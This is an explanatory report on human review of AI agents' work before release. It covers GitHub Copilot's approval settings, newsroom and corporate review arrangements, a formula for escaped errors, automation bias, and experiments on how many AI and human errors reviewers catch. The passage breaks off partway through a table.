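# Human review of AI agents' work before publication, and what happens when review staff are cut

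## What it means to review an agent's work before publication

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company database, with little human input along the way. Organisations use agents to write software, news stories, research reports and replies to customers. Many of them have the output reviewed before publication by a person who can approve, correct or stop it. Publication, or release, here includes putting code into service, applying a moderation decision and sending an email to a client. Review is meant to catch material errors, which are mistakes that would call for a correction, or cause harm or expense, if they were published. A misquoted official or a security hole is a material error, but a clumsy sentence in a report is not.

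### From assignment to release

Software development is a well-documented example because GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, publishes the rules for its Copilot coding agent. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug.

The first control limits who can give the agent work. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent responds only to users who have permission to change the project's code, and it writes only to separate working copies, so the live version stays unchanged. While an agent works, the person who assigned the task can usually interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, a rival coding agent, interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages.

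The agent's work then goes through automated checks. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) describes how the agent runs the project's own tests, along with scanners that look for security faults and for passwords left in the code by accident. The agent also has an AI checker, a model that examines another model's output before a person does or instead of one, check its work. When any of these checks finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before asking for human review. No person acts at this stage, though the project's administrators choose which checks run and can switch off the slow ones.

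The agent now submits a pull request, a proposal to merge its change into the main code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the project requires approvals, someone other than the developer who assigned the task must approve the change before it can be merged. That reviewer can also send the work back or edit the code directly. By default, a person must press a button before the project's automated workflows run on the new code, since those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Once someone merges the change, the team can only correct it by reversing or patching it.

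Administrators can loosen these rules, and in 2026 GitHub gave them more ways to do it. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that they could drop the button press, and explained that waiting for a person slows the work down. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that they could count the AI checker's approval toward the required number. That setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to particular files. When it is on and a project requires only one approval, a change can satisfy the rule without any person having read it.

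At the Cleveland Plain Dealer, reporters hand their notes to an AI "rewrite desk". A generative AI tool drafts the story, a human editor reviews the draft, and the reporter checks it a last time before publication, according to Business Report (2026). The paper uses the tool mostly for short, straightforward stories from the suburbs. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that the editor, Chris Quinn, advertised for a specialist to run the chatbot and fact-check its output, hoping that reporters would spend more time gathering information and less time typing. Both the specialist and the reporter can stop a story. The Plain Dealer gives the final check to the person who supplied the raw material, whereas GitHub denies the requester a vote. An outside reviewer has less invested in the work, but only the reporter knows first-hand what the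 sources said.

### Where to put the check

The simplest arrangement is to check every item before release. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, does this with internal reports that agents draft. Its guidance treats each report as a first draft that specialists must review and approve before anyone relies on it, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The guide also says that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale, which is why other arrangements exist.

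An organisation can review a sample of the agent's work. Reviewers fix the errors they find in the sample, and the organisation publishes the rest unchanged. The sample is mainly useful for estimating how many errors the unread items contain.

Alternatively, reviewers can check only the items that a rule or a model has flagged as doubtful. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that have a model score its confidence in each response. The teams send experts the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is a sensible precaution, because wrong answers with high scores would otherwise go unreviewed.

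The remaining option is to let the agent's output take effect at once and have people audit it later, correcting what they can. It costs the least to run and is the fastest for whoever is waiting on the output, but it works only if finding an error late still helps.

Review has to happen before publication because some outputs can't be recalled. Someone can move a meeting that an agent booked on the wrong day, but nobody can take back an email that gave a customer the wrong terms. A later audit may teach the organisation something, but it can't undo that email. IMDA therefore asks for human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.

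IMDA's guide gives the example of Dayos, which sells business automation software. Dayos let an agent handle its internal IT requests after scoring each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Type of request | Share of requests | What the agent may do | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests | 60% | Resolve them | Audit of a cross-section every two weeks |
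| Failed connections, changes to accounting categories | 30% | Diagnose and propose a fix | An engineer approves every fix before it runs |
| Security changes, putting code into service | 10% | Nothing | People do the work |

Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through its public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, checking every irreversible action beforehand would take little reviewer time. But nearly half of the traffic was software engineering, and the figure counts single actions instead of finished work. Irreversible outcomes may be more common for a news desk or a customer-service team, where nearly everything that matters ends in a message somebody reads.

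Many outputs can be only partly corrected after release. An editor can correct a published story, but readers who have already moved on won't see the correction. Reversing a code change doesn't restore the customer records that the code deleted while it was running. For these outputs, it is useful to ask how much of the damage would happen before a correction could arrive.

### Counting the errors that get out

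The following terms help compare review arrangements. The error rate is the share of an agent's outputs that contain a material error before review. Coverage is the share of all outputs that a person reviews. The detection rate is the share of reviewed faulty outputs that the reviewer identifies as faulty. An escaped error is a material error that reaches publication because nobody checked the output or the reviewer missed the error. A false alarm occurs when a reviewer rejects a correct output or wrongly changes it.

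If reviewers pick items at random, the number of errors among the reviewed items is items × error rate × coverage. Reviewers catch a fraction of those equal to the detection rate. Subtracting the catches from the total gives

escaped errors = items × error rate × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

In an invented example, agents produce 1,000 items a week, and 50 of them (5%) have a material error. A person spends 10 minutes reviewing each item. Reviewers catch 60% of the faulty items, so they find 30 and miss 20. Reviewing takes about 167 hours a week, or roughly four full-time jobs, and a manager looking for savings will notice those jobs first. The 60% is an assumption, and a measured rate should replace it wherever one exists.

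Changing one number at a time gives the following.

| Coverage | Detection rate | Escaped errors per week | Review hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 20 | 167 |
| 50%, at random | 60% | 35 | 83 |
| 20%, at random | 60% | 44 | 33 |
| 100% | 30% | 35 | 167 |

The formula uses only the product of coverage and detection, so halving either one lets through the same number of extra errors. A manager can see a cut in coverage because it appears in the budget and somebody has to sign it off. When detection falls, 15 more errors a week reach the public, but the manager sees no change because the reviewers are still at work and every item still carries an approval.

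The assumption of a random sample matters when an organisation reviews only flagged items. Suppose 20% of the items are flagged and they contain 70% of the errors. Then 29 errors escape, compared with 44 if reviewers check a random 20%. If the flags are poor and the flagged items contain only 10% of the errors, 47 escape, which is worse than with a random selection. The formula still holds in both cases if coverage is replaced with the share of errors in the reviewed items. It also assumes that reviewers fix the errors they catch without introducing new ones.

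The formula leaves out false alarms, which cost money and can spoil good work. Correct items outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1 in the example, so even a low error rate on correct items produces many false alarms. If reviewers wrongly rejected 4% of the 950 correct items, they would raise 38 false alarms a week while catching 30 faulty items.

### Why a reviewer can look and still miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It can lead to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because no machine flagged it, or errors of commission, when a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite having better evidence. Reviewers can make both kinds of error. According to GitHub, Copilot's code review now includes a statement of whether the change looks ready to approve, so a human reviewer may see Copilot's assessment before forming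 an opinion. IMDA says the tendency is strongest with systems that have performed reliably in the past.

The underlying difficulty is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including watching the automatic system in case it goes wrong. She argued that people do this badly for reasons that more effort cannot fix. Experiments had found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

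A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether the system is doing the job properly. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it can be good enough to check them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. Operators who no longer run the process also lose the practice that would let them recognise a fault. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day were relying on the experience of former manual operators, which their successors would not have.

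Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to reviewing drafts. Her operators watched dials in real time, while a reviewer has a finished text, can take as long as the employer allows, and must make a decision on each item. Checking an answer is also sometimes easier than producing it, as when a reviewer compares a quotation with a recording. But reviewers, like operators, are looking for something rare. In the invented example, one item in 20 is faulty, so a reviewer encounters one every three hours and 20 minutes of reading. If the agent improves until only 1% of its items are faulty, the gap grows to more than 16 hours, or two full working days. The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but Bainbridge's argument is a reason to expect it to fall as agents get better.

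Better agents may still be worth using. With an error rate of 2%, the 1,000 items contain 20 errors, so reviewers who caught none of them would let through 20, the same number as today. However, those reviewers would spend 167 hours a week for no benefit.

### How common human checking is

The widely repeated figure that 74% of deployed agents rely on human evaluation comes from a small subset of responses to a survey by Pan and colleagues. Between July and October 2025, they collected 306 responses from people who build agents, recruiting through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, an industry meetup and professional networks. Of these responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 of the 86 included an answer to the one behind the figure.

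The researchers asked those respondents to select all the methods "currently integrated into your system" that gave them confidence in consistently high-quality output, however they defined high quality. Of the 31 who answered, 23 (74.2%) chose a manual method. Manual methods included expert review, checking citations by hand, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. A team could therefore be counted for red teaming alone, even if nobody read its outputs before release. Respondents did not rank the methods, so their answers don't show that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, as the paper's summary says. The sample is also small enough that, even if it had been drawn at random from all deployed agents, which it was not, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

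The interviews in the same study are better evidence of actual review. Pan and colleagues studied 20 deployments in depth and found people acting as final verifiers. In one deployment, the agent recommends an action and an engineer carries it out. In the survey, 68% of the 60 systems for which respondents answered the question ran for ten steps or fewer before needing a user's input. That keeps users fairly involved, but input in the middle of a task is not the same as a check on the finished product.

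Anthropic reached a similar figure with a different method. In its sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's manual checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the company calls the estimate an upper bound. Anthropic also cannot see what its customers do with the results, so a person may have later reviewed some actions that looked autonomous. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Neither study measured coverage, the share of finished outputs that a person reads before release.

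Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That view is reasonable for software under development, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. But Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

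## How many errors human reviewers catch

Programmers can run an agent's code before they approve it, but a successful run only shows that the code works in the cases they tried. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defective code. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent about it. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the automated tests had missed, or 39%.

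In the invented example of 1,000 items a week, reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones and miss 20. If they caught 39%, they would miss about 30. Experiments on other kinds of work have found both higher and lower catch rates.

### Defects that pass the tests

Each participant worked on six tasks, each of which called for one function in the programming language Python, such as code that totals a customer's charges. The agent wrote its version directly into the file. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automated tests, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the other two, it passed the tests but had a hidden defect that broke one of the written requirements. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed the tests, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

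Participants readily spotted the faults that made the tests fail, but the hidden defects were harder to catch. One participant in 12 fixed a function that merged back-to-back classes in the same room when it should have merged only overlapping ones. Nine in 12 fixed a function that ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. Between 25% and 50% of participants fixed each of the other four defects.

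In 65 of the 71 cases, participants made at least one check beyond the tests, but in 23 of those the check was generic, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to check its work without telling it what to look for. An example can expose a mistake about refunds only if it includes a refund, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants failed to fix 43 defects, 34 of them because nobody tried anything that could reveal them. In five cases the participant produced the revealing result but didn't see what it meant. In the other four, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to repair it.

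Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed AI agents long tasks were not detectably better at checking the results than people who seldom did.

The experiment is fairly similar to a developer deciding whether to accept an agent's code. GitHub's Copilot agent tries to fix failed tests before it requests human review, so its reviewers, like the participants, mostly face defects that the tests don't expose. But the participants were checking work they had requested themselves, with no second reviewer. The functions were also short, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes.

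The agent's code was also defective in four tasks out of six, far more often than an employer would tolerate. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three, which gave them a clearer warning than reviewers at work usually get. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "a trap in the questions". Participants' success with hidden defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made further checks just as often, but aimed them better and understood the results more often.

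### Wrong answers with a reasonable-looking record

When an agent does research on the web, the reviewer may have no test to run. The reviewer gets an answer and a record of how the agent reached it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use such records. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

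The researchers first watched people use the system's normal display, which lists every step along with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate but still didn't get the right answer.

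In another task, a participant believed the record when it showed that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. They could also change the agent's plan or take over the browser, so these results reflect how people steer an agent as well as how they review its work.

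The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium question, an assumption might be that the family lives outside Washington state. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different questions, so easier questions may explain some of the gap.

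Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows that the agent visited a suitable website but may not show that the agent misread the page. The specification directed participants' attention to the result, but it also made reviewing slower.

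For the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Reviewers could click on a requirement to see the relevant text and screenshot, and a coloured symbol showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the normal display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes for each answer.

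Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the normal display and 77% with the new one, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display, and that they rejected two of the 24 correct answers with the normal display and none with the new one. The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from fewer false alarms.

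The new display did seem to save time. When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds with the normal display. There were only 13 catches with each display, so the difference could be due to chance.

Of the AI experiments, this one is the closest to review before publication, because the work was finished and the reviewer had to say whether it was right. The 54% is a rough figure because it comes from 24 judgements that weren't independent. Even if they had been, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

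### Confidence is a poor guide

In the programming experiment, asking participants how sure they were would have told a manager almost nothing about which approvals to recheck. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each task, and in 34 of the 43 cases where a hidden defect survived, they chose 4 or 5. Average confidence was 4.1 for the back-to-back classes, which one person in 12 fixed, and 4.5 for the refunds, which nine in 12 fixed. Seeing their first-round results didn't make participants' confidence noticeably more accurate in the second round.

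Microsoft's new display made this problem worse. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the normal display and 4.8 with the new one. The researchers had made the new display by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so it showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. A display like this can save a reviewer time but also make a missed error harder to suspect later, because the reviewer felt sure when approving the work.

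Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more useful. Sixteen participants in the programming experiment fixed one hidden defect and missed another. On average, they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, out of 5, on the task where they fixed the defect. The ratings didn't work for comparing people, because some give themselves higher marks than others.

Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses, measured their heart rate and breathing with a watch, and logged their typing and cursor movements. The clearest signal was time, which averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Participants presumably spent some of the extra time on repairs, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

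Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Their typing speed and the distance they moved the cursor didn't distinguish the two outcomes. An employer that judged reviewers by keyboard activity could therefore mistake the most careful ones for idle.

Gaze didn't reliably indicate whether people had succeeded. Across all the hidden-defect tasks, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they succeeded than when they failed, but among the 16 people who both succeeded and failed, their eyes settled on more points per minute when they succeeded. Heart rate and breathing didn't differ reliably between successes and failures either.

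### Asking for advice is not reviewing

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that people followed an AI assistant's wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The experiment did not measure how often reviewers catch an agent's errors, so this result does not mean that they catch only 20% of them.

Participants solved seven puzzles designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a pen and a notebook might cost €11 together, with the notebook costing €10 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs €1, but it costs 50 cents. Some participants could consult a chatbot beside the puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

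The 79.8% comes from the first of three experiments, in which 238 of the 359 participants had the chatbot. They opened it for 53% of the puzzles on which it was set to be wrong, and the 79.8% covers only those puzzles. The total of 1,372 participants covers all three experiments and a small online group that repeated the first. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 1,375, a negligible difference.) Across all of these participants, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer the other 7.1% of the time.

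The puzzle-solvers chose to ask for help, in some cases probably because they didn't know how to solve the puzzle, and they had to work out the answer themselves to know whether the advice was sound. A reviewer is given a finished document to check for faults, whether or not they wanted help, and can often compare it with something such as an interview recording or a list of requirements. But each puzzle-solver had only one number to judge, while a reviewer may have to find one wrong figure in a 20-page report. Reviewers could therefore miss a smaller or larger share of errors than 79.8%.

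Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The wrong advice led people away from answers they would have found alone, which is an error of commission. A reviewer who reads an agent's conclusion before looking at the evidence may run the same risk. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

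In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. It also followed correct advice slightly more often, so it was better at telling good advice from bad. Because the group received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Most employers would struggle to give such immediate feedback, since an error that a reviewer misses may be discovered weeks later or never.

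Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, presents the findings as important to anyone who manages people. Shaw was more cautious in an interview for PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, calling the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

### Experts reading human work miss most errors too

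Tests of scientific journals' expert reviewers provide a baseline from before AI agents existed. In three trials, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of planted errors. A planted error is a mistake that someone deliberately adds to work awaiting review, to test whether reviewers catch it, and removes before publication. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites these trials while arguing that agents now produce research faster than people can check it.

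The earliest such experiment at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, dates from 1998. Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 responded. On average the reviewers commented on two of the errors. 16% found none, and nobody found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. One group received the paper in the journal's usual way and didn't know about the experiment. The groups' results didn't differ significantly, so the low scores are hard to attribute to reviewers treating the exercise as artificial.

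Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results of the paper they were reviewing failed to support its conclusions. Employers would most want reviewers to catch this kind of mistake in an agent's report, and checking individual figures would not reveal it.

The largest trial, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested whether training helps reviewers. It compared *BMJ* reviewers who attended a workshop, reviewers who used a self-teaching package and reviewers who had no training. The reviewers were unpaid, knew that the papers were part of a study and had three weeks for each review. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), the same team analysed the data to see which errors the 607 reviewers had found.

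Each of the three test papers contained nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two. Training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined 10 studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

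These trials resemble review before publication in that experts read a complete document to help an editor decide whether to publish it. But scientific papers are longer and more technical than most of what agents write for companies, and the researchers had added many errors to them. The reviewers missed most of the errors even though people had written the papers. So if reviewers miss half of an agent's errors, automation bias may be part of the reason, but it isn't needed to explain a low detection rate.

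### Why a detection rate doesn't travel

The table brings together the main results. The journal trials used only faulty papers, so they have no false alarms to report.

| Study | People and material | What counted as a catch | Catches | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people, short pieces of code | Fixing a hidden defect | 28 of 71 (39%) | Not reported |
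| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three summary formats | 12 technology employees, answers from the web | Judging a wrong answer correctly | 39%, 52% and 65% | 8%, 17% and 0% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, normal and new display | 12 other technology employees, answers from the web | Rejecting a wrong answer | 13 of 24 (54%) with each | 2 of 24 and 0 of 24 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 238 people with a chatbot, puzzles | Rejecting wrong advice after asking for it | 20% | 7% |
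| Shaw and Nave, pay and feedback | 238 people with a chatbot, puzzles | Rejecting wrong advice after asking for it | 42% | 8% |
| Godlee, Gale and Martyn | 221 reviewers, one medical paper | Commenting on a planted error | 2 of 8 on average (25%) | – |
| Trial in Gusev and Bernal Neira | 203 reviewers, one paper | Finding a major error | About a third of 10 | – |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 reviewers for each of three medical papers | Finding a major error | 2.58 to 3.0 of 9 (29% to 33%) | – |

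The percentages measure different things. The journal trials counted errors, while the formula for escaped errors uses the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer identifies. In the 1998 trial, reviewers found 25% of the errors, but 84% of reviewers found at least one. If a single discovery sends a document back for a full recheck, such reviewers would stop most documents with eight errors but a much smaller share of those with only one. Even in the programming experiment, where each faulty piece of code had one defect, participants recognised a few defects that they failed to fix. An organisation where someone else makes the repairs might count those as catches.

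The detection rate can depend more on the mix of errors than on the reviewers. Suppose 80% of the errors in one office are like the missing refunds and 20% are like the merged classes. Reviewers as skilled as Dissanayake's participants would catch just over 60% of them, but just over 20% if the proportions were reversed. The mix also changes over time. If a new automated test removed the easy errors before a person saw them, the detection rate would fall even though the reviewers were as careful as before and fewer errors were published.

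Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they should be at work. At least half of the outputs judged in the programming and web studies were faulty, compared with one in 20 in the invented example. People may catch fewer errors when errors are rarer. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people supplied those 11 cases, so this is weak evidence, but it fits Bainbridge's argument that people lose concentration when little goes wrong. Professional reviewers may do better than laboratory volunteers because they know the material and have more to lose.

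Reviewers' tools can also affect how many errors they catch. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior researchers with an online checklist spotted missing information in reports of medical trials more accurately than journals' usual review process did. The checklist listed what a complete report should contain, so it would be less useful for catching statements that are clearly reported but false.

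None of these experiments measured whether reviewers' edits improved the work as a whole. To learn how many errors its own reviewers catch, an employer has to test them on the kinds of mistakes its agents make, for instance by planting known errors in the review queue. It should record the results separately for each kind of error, since an average could hide a defect that only one reviewer in 12 would catch.

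## When human editing improves AI work and when it makes it worse

A reviewer can catch some errors and still leave the work worse by changing things that were right. As agents improve, their work contains fewer errors to fix and more correct material that a reviewer could make worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which better AI models produced better work on their own, but people using those models did not.

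### People with AI against AI alone

Merali, an economist at Yale, registered the study plan in advance and gave business tasks to more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts. Most came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and a screening survey excluded about 90% of applicants. Each participant worked with one of 13 AI models, assigned at random, or with none. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and professionals with over five years' experience in the field graded the results out of 7.

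The comparison with AI alone covers five "non-agentic" tasks, which required analysis and writing but no outside tools. In one, a manager chose a steel supplier for a construction project. In another, a consultant planned a skincare company's response to a viral complaint. Merali also had 11 models do these tasks alone and had their 109 answers graded the same way.

| Who did the task | Average grade out of 7 |
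|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | About 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | About 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | About 4.3 |

People raised the weaker models' grades by up to one point, but with the strongest models they scored roughly one point lower than the AI did alone. Merali concludes that participants "actively degrade" the better answers.

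The individual averages are rough, because there were only about ten AI-only answers per model, but the trends are more reliable. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the AI-only grade by about half a point. For people with AI, the estimated change was close to zero, though the margin of error allows for a gain about half as large as the AI's. People's results may therefore have been rising slowly, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

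### Why this was not a test of review

Participants had a task and a chatbot to help with it, but no finished answer to check. They could ask for a complete memo, ask for a few ideas or write most of it themselves, and on average they rated their use of the chatbot at 3.6 out of 5. Many of them may never have seen an answer that would have earned a 5 or 6, and if so, they can't have made one worse. A vague request to the chatbot could lower the grade as much as a bad edit.

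One of the nine tasks in the full experiment resembled review. Managers received a junior analyst's report on investing in Greece, with a warning that an AI had probably written it and that several figures looked wrong. They had to correct it against two long reports from the International Monetary Fund. But Merali classed this task as agentic, so the comparison with AI alone excludes it.

The pay may also have affected the results. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more. A 7 paid no more than a 5, so participants had no financial reason to improve an answer that already seemed good enough. But this can't fully explain an average of 4.3, since anyone who turned a 6 into a 4 lost half their pay. If participants did have excellent answers, they probably didn't recognise how good those answers were.

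The participants were experienced, but their unassisted work averaged only 3.5. Specialists whose own work would earn a 6 might well improve a draft that earned a 5. An employer therefore can't assume its reviewers would do what these participants did.

An average grade also doesn't show whether people removed rare, serious errors. Suppose an editor makes 99 reports slightly clumsier and deletes an invented safety figure from the hundredth. The average grade could fall even though the editor removed the only error that would have hurt anyone. Counting material errors before and after editing is therefore a much better measure than grading general quality.

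### Other evidence on combining people and AI

Merali's result fits a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, a unit based on how much individual results vary. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. That is a demanding comparison, because the better performer is known only after the results are in, while an employer has to choose beforehand.

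The same team's 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found that the effect of combining a person with an AI depended on which was better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), when the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

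In the newer analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. They caution that dividing the work may not have caused the better results, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. The tasks and working arrangements also varied so widely that the overall average is a poor guide to any one review desk.

*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to review because its participants edited a fixed draft. The drafts were abstracts of scientific papers, written by either the original researchers or an AI. The team analysed 869 editing sessions using computed measures of style, such as how clearly a sentence shows who did what. Editing improved the lowest-scoring passages and made the highest-scoring ones worse, with no overall gain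 in quality.

Part of that pattern would appear even if people edited at random, since almost any change to an unusually good or bad passage moves it towards the average. The measures also can't detect false statements, so removing one wouldn't count as an improvement.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), which describes the experiment that produced these editing sessions, reports more favourable results. Other experts voted to accept or reject each abstract without knowing where it came from. Abstracts with careful changes of style were more likely to be accepted, especially when the editors knew that an AI had written the draft. But the editors chose how much to change, so the link may exist because more skilful editors made more of these careful changes.

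### How trusting a better model can lower output

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) offer a different reason why better AI may not lead to better results. In their mathematical model, people check the AI's work too little.

A worker has a fixed number of hours and handles each project in three steps:

1. The worker spends a fixed time, t₀, setting up the project.
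2. The AI attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs). Here s is the size of the AI system and α is how much that size helps with this kind of task.
3. The worker spends time t checking the result. If the AI has failed, the worker puts it right with probability 1 − e^(−t).

A project fails only if both the AI and the worker fail, which has probability e^(−αs) × e^(−t). With C hours available, the worker completes C ÷ (t₀ + t) projects, so the expected number of successes is

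successful projects = C ÷ (t₀ + t) × (1 − e^(−αs − t))

More checking raises the chance that each project succeeds but leaves time for fewer projects. As the AI improves, a worker finds less to fix, so they should spend less time checking and take on more projects. A worker who judges the AI correctly always gains from a better model.

A worker who is wrong about α chooses the checking time that would be best for the AI they imagine, but the real AI determines how many projects succeed.

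Suppose that setting up a project takes 20 minutes, that five minutes of checking would fix 63% of the AI's failures, and that three workers each have 40 hours a week. The first judges the AI accurately. The second overrates it, believing that a model with a 50% success rate succeeds 80% of the time. The third underrates it, believing that the same model succeeds 29% of the time. The table applies the formula to each worker, keeping the degree of misjudgement constant as the AI improves.

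| AI's success rate alone | Successes a week, AI judged accurately | AI overrated | AI underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no useful help) | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 25% | 73 | 71 | 73 |
| 50% | 78 | 60 | 77 |
| 80% | 96 | 96 | 89 |

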